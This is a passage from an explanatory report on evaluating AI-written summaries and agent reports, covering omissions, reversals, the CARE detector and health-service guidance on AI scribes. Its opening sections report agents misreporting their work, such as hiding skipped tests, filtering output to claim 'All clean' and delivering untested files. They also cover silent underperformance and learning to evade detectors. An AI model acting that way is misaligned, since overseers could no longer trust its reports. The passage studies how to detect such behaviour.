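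The researchers propose testing evaluators with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the work, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. They have not tested whether training on such scores would help, and they warn that a model could learn to evade an imperfect detector.

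Penalties need similar care. If a model loses more reward for admitting that it skipped a test than for not mentioning it, training will favour not mentioning it.

### Why the check needs an independent record

Listing the important facts first makes omissions easier to find, but the list can't include facts that its source omits. If a model leaves a shortcut out of both its reasoning and its final report, a checker that uses the reasoning as its source could rate the report fully faithful and complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore compare reports with a log of actions that the surrounding software records automatically.

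A reviewer can also find omissions by comparing saved files. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run.

Even an automatic log can be incomplete, because the agent chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. The agent that reported "All clean" had filtered the output, so the log could not show whether the tool had found any errors. In that case, a reviewer could rerun the tool on the finished code.

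It is harder to detect when a model underperforms without saying so, because an unfinished task may have been too difficult for it. OpenAI found the performance gap by comparing results on matched tasks that were described differently. Such a comparison can show that a model tends to do less when a task is described in a certain way, but not whether it held back on a particular task.

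## Should polarity errors and omissions be scored separately?

A company that tests a summariser can publish one overall score, or it can report separately how often the summaries reverse their sources and how much they leave out. The argument for separate scores has four premises:

1. An overall score can stay high when a summary reverses or omits a decisive statement.
2. The two errors need different test material. Reversals need minimal pairs (two texts that differ in one small edit), and omissions need a list of the facts in the source.
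3. The number of errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do.
4. Separate tests add enough information to justify their cost.

The first three arguments hold up well against the objections to them. The fourth is convincing for tests that a buyer or developer runs on a product, but less convincing for systems that flag possible errors in every summary.

### What an overall score hides

A summary can be accurate and useful but still leave out too much. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, an AI assistant summarised 62 patients' charts. The summaries got high ratings for accuracy in 84% of cases and for usefulness in 81%, but 45% got a negative rating for omitting pertinent information.

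Some benchmarks already score faithfulness and completeness separately. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 150 documents of six kinds, including news stories, medical papers and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o listed possible key facts for each document, and three models voted on which to keep. Paid annotators then assessed faithfulness by checking each summary sentence against the source, and completeness by checking each key fact against the summary. A third score, conciseness, falls when a summary includes sentences without key facts.

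The table shows the English results for six models from 2024. The last column is the plain average of the three scores.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 53% | 80% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88% | 51% | 85% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87% | 37% | 74% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 55% | 82% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 50% | 78% | 71.4% |
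| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 39% | 81% | 68.0% |

These models are too old for their scores to tell us how current ones perform, but the pattern is still useful. Faithfulness varies by only 6 points, while completeness varies by 18. Gemma 2 is slightly more faithful than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its summaries include only 37% of the key facts, compared with 55% for Gemini. Qwen 2.5 has a slightly higher average than Gemini, although Gemini's summaries include more of the key facts.

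Instead of averaging scores for the two kinds of error, a good enough judge could fail any summary with a dangerous error of either kind, which would make special tests unnecessary. But developers can find out whether a judge is good at catching both kinds only by measuring each separately. Judges are improving, but one version of the Gemini judge that Fox and colleagues tried still scored 0.961 in paired discrimination on added or altered facts and only 0.683 on omissions. On a test set with four added or altered facts for every omission, it would average about 0.91 and look excellent despite its weakness on omissions.

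### Edited pairs and lists of facts

A fact list can catch both errors, but it catches reversals only if the checker compares meaning carefully. In the discharge letter, reversing the ibuprofen warning lowers completeness as much as deleting it, provided the checker marks the listed fact as not stated when the summary says "She should take ibuprofen". Minimal pairs test whether it does. A fact list also can't expose invented claims.

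Lists seem to make people's judgements more consistent. In the benchmark by Min, Lee and colleagues, three annotators agreed more about whether a summary stated a listed fact (0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) than about whether a sentence was faithful (0.58). But some of this difference may come from how the labels were collected. For the listed facts, annotators saw one model's verdict before giving their own, while for faithfulness they saw arguments for both sides. The researchers found that showing annotators a model's verdict first can inflate agreement. In an earlier benchmark that did this for faithfulness, 95% of the wrong labels they found matched the model's verdict.

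Developers can also train a system to pass a published test such as LexFlip, which edits Quebec law by fixed rules. Baral therefore calls LexFlip a necessary condition and "not a benchmark to optimise". A metric that fails it should not be used to decide whether a simplified clause is safe to publish. Baral recommends using metrics to choose which clauses a person should review first.

A buyer can reduce the risk by making new pairs from its own documents and keeping them private. The set should include harmless rewordings to reveal false alarms. Fact lists are open to similar abuse because a summariser can raise its completeness score by including nearly everything, though a conciseness score will reveal this.

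### CARE, a system with two detectors

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built separate detectors for unsupported statements and omissions in medical summaries in *CARE*. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence five times on a three-step scale, and the system averages the ratings. The model rates summary sentences on how well the source supports them. It rates source sentences on both their importance and whether the summary leaves them out, because an omission matters only if the missing sentence is important.

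If $p_{\text{sup}}$, $p_{\text{imp}}$ and $p_{\text{miss}}$ are the scores for support, importance and being missing, the rules are

$$\text{flag a summary sentence if } p_{\text{sup}} \le \lambda$$

$$\text{flag a source sentence if } p_{\text{imp}} \ge \tau \text{ and } p_{\text{miss}} \ge \gamma$$

The researchers set the three thresholds on documents with known errors, so that the errors the flags miss should stay under a chosen limit, which was 15% in the main tests. The limit means something different for each detector. For unsupported statements, it is the share of documents with at least one that the system fails to flag. For omissions, it is the average share of a document's omissions that the system fails to flag:

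$$L = \frac{\text{omitted sentences without a flag}}{\text{all omitted sentences}}$$

The second limit is looser because one missed allergy in a long record barely changes $L$. On the long documents, the detector could meet this limit and still miss at least one omission in 56% to 94% of cases.

The two omission thresholds, one for importance and one for missing content, have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested threshold for missing content, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. When they set both together, each detector missed under 15% of omissions on all five kinds of document.

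| Source | Unsupported sentences caught | Share of summary flagged | Omissions caught | Share of source flagged | Source sentences to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 83% | 24% | 90% | 26% | 2 |
| Consultations | 88% | 14% | 89% | 29% | 15 |
| Hospital stays | 86% | 14% | 90% | 62% | 71 |
| Biomedical articles | 86% | 8% | 92% | 72% | 122 |
| Discharge records | 95% | 23% | 91% | 66% | 236 |

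Finding most of the omissions takes far more reading than finding most of the unsupported sentences. For an average discharge record, a doctor would have to check 8 flagged sentences in the summary for unsupported content, but 236 in the source for omissions, which is two thirds of the record. A guarantee about missed errors is little help if it requires that much rereading.

The results also depend on GPT-5's error labels. Its mistakes may resemble those of GPT-5-mini, which would make the detectors look better than they are. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents, and the system flagged 88% (73 of 83) of the summary sentences they considered unsupported, so the detector for unsupported sentences, at least, doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5's labels.

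Neither detector separates reversals from other errors, nor do the forms that human reviewers use. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians about accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of discharge documents, lists seven categories of error, including omissions, hallucinations, factual errors and contradictions. A reversed instruction could reasonably be classed as a factual error or a contradiction, so even this form would not give a separate count of reversals.

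### Harm and the reader

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reviewers found six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-written drafts. The invention recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, whereas many doctors had not thought the omitted items worth including. Six physicians had written their own notes on the same patients, and they left out the same item as the AI in 21 of the 36 relevant notes.

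The researchers infer from this that the missing items were unimportant. That is plausible but not certain, because doctors leave out important facts too. In other audits, serious omissions have outnumbered serious inventions, so neither type of error is always more dangerous, and a test has to grade each error by the harm it could do.

Such grades depend on who will read the summary. Min, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their key facts do not account for this, because one reader of a medical paper may want the treatments and another the number of people affected. Even two clinicians can disagree about the same note. When two clinicians each labelled the omissions in a set of consultation notes, CARE's thresholds missed 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, against a limit of 15%.

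Disagreement between graders is a good reason to distrust a completeness score that comes without an explanation, but combining that score with faithfulness would only hide the disagreement. Written rubrics can reduce it. A report can also say whom the grades are for, such as the next doctor to treat the patient, and give a second set for a reader with different needs. The harm of a reversal also depends on the reader. Reversed advice about driving matters more to a bus driver than to someone who doesn't drive.

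### Good condensation and strict scoring

A strict completeness score can penalize good editing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians merging repeated passages, turning long paragraphs into lists, and deleting text irrelevant to their specialty. A checker that treated every deletion as a loss would score their improved notes lower than the drafts.

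In CARE's discharge records, GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences as omissions, or roughly 220 per record, although the average summary had only about 36 sentences. Some of these omissions are repeats, since hospital notes often copy earlier text, and about 19% of the sentences that CARE flagged in these records repeated something it had already flagged. Even so, a summary a tenth as long as its source could not meet such a demanding standard of completeness.

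Strict scoring causes a similar problem for faithfulness. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at Augnito, which sells AI scribes, had an AI judge check notes from 100 consultations. When the judge accepted only what the transcript stated explicitly, it rejected 35.2% of the notes' claims on average. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial pain" because the patient had said "after I eat". A second version could accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up drug names and diagnoses. It rejected 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers rejected.

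The second version may be too lenient. It accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor had never mentioned a referral. That claim is unsupported under the definition of faithfulness, even if the advice is sensible. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), a scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment nobody mentioned to the patient may need registration as a medical device. The similar averages also don't show that the judge and the human reviewers rejected the same claims.

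It is better to report completeness scores by severity than to treat all omissions leniently. A note that keeps the penicillin allergy but omits how often the patient drinks wine would then lose no points on critical facts. Supporting and peripheral facts can have their own scores, which a buyer who values short notes can ignore.

### Whether more flags help reviewers

Every extra flag takes a reviewer's time, and reviewers who see many false alarms may stop reading the flags. On consultation notes, only about a third of the source sentences that CARE flagged were omissions according to GPT-5's labels. This objection applies to systems that flag errors in everyday use, but much less to a test that a developer or hospital runs once for each version of a product, because the doctors who use the product never see those flags.

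Such a test is also fairly cheap. CARE's model fees were $0.87 per discharge record, the longest kind of document, and most of that went on rating importance. Testing 200 records would cost about $174 in fees, although the clinicians' time to check the labels would probably cost much more.

The best evidence on everyday use is a small trial in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half with CARE's flags. They edited each summary and highlighted important facts it had left out.

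| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The trial's main result, the rise to 79.0%, counts an omission as found whenever CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own rate rose by 10 points, which could be due to chance. When a model checked the edited summaries, it found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE. The flags added no time, but the trial does not show that they led to better summaries.

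### What doctors catch

Health services rely on doctors to correct AI drafts. But in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind in AI-drafted patient messages. If a hospital's doctors caught errors at the same rate, about two thirds to three quarters of them would reach patients.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, suggests that omissions may be harder for people to spot than polarity errors. It also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In CARE's trial, clinicians who were shown no flags found half of the omissions. They had been asked to look for missing facts, which may have helped, but the studies differ too much to be sure.

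A hospital that adds an AI judge to its doctors' review needs separate scores, even if the doctors miss both kinds of error equally often. The judge will help much more with invented and altered facts than with omissions, and separate scores show the hospital which errors it still relies mainly on doctors to catch.

### What health authorities ask for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations to ask suppliers for evidence of accuracy, including the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions" as validated by users such as clinicians, but it does not define an omission or explain how to count one. NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

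Under the same guidance, organisations should audit notes regularly and collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Separate scores would be most useful for this monitoring, since a hospital could compare its own omission rate with the one the supplier reported.

Other advice is for individual clinicians. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells them to check each summary for hallucinations, "over-summarisation and missing information", ideally as soon as the consultation ends. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output as accurate and complete. HPCA, in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, advises clinicians in New South Wales to allow time to correct the notes and add relevant information. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited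 in May 2026, says professionals must check the notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review.

That last document's sample wording for patients says that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. Deletion protects privacy, but if the transcript is deleted too, nobody can later check which facts from the consultation the notes omit. A hospital that wants to measure completeness has to draw its sample before deletion or use acted consultations.

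The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners points out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes* that some relevant information is never spoken aloud, such as a recent test result in the patient's record or a sign of distress that the doctor notices. A note could omit all of this and still get full marks for completeness if it were scored against a list drawn only from the transcript, even a full one.

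### What a test report should state

A useful report would give separate results for reversals and omissions, with enough detail for readers to judge the test itself. The entries in this example are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversals in the product's summaries | People confirmed 8 among the sentences that the checker flagged in 500 notes. |
| Reversal sensitivity of the checker, by type | It caught 144 of 150 dropped negations and 120 of 150 changes between "must" and "may". |
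| False alarms for reversals | It flagged 12 of 300 harmless rewordings. |
| Completeness by severity | The notes stated 97% of critical facts, 85% of supporting facts and 40% of peripheral facts. |
| False alarms for omissions | The checker reported a missing critical fact in 5 of 100 notes that had them all. |
| How the fact list was made | A model listed facts from the transcript and the patient's record. Two clinicians corrected the list and graded each fact for the next doctor to treat the patient. |

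The count of reversals means little unless we know what share of them the checker catches. If all eight confirmed reversals were changes between "must" and "may", and the checker catches 80% of such changes, the notes probably contain about ten of them.

The entry on the fact list should also include the name of the model that wrote the list, whether that model is related to the summariser or the checker, and how often the clinicians agreed before they settled their differences. A model that omits a certain kind of fact from a note may also omit it from the list.

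A small test can't establish a low miss rate, even if the checker catches every error. A checker that misses 15% of reversals still has a $0.85^{18}$, or 5.4%, chance of catching all 18 in a test. With 19 reversals the chance falls to 4.6%, so 19 is the smallest number that can rule out a 15% miss rate with 95% confidence. CARE needs at least 19 documents to set its omission thresholds for the same reason. To rule out a 1% miss rate, a checker would have to catch 299 reversals out of 299.
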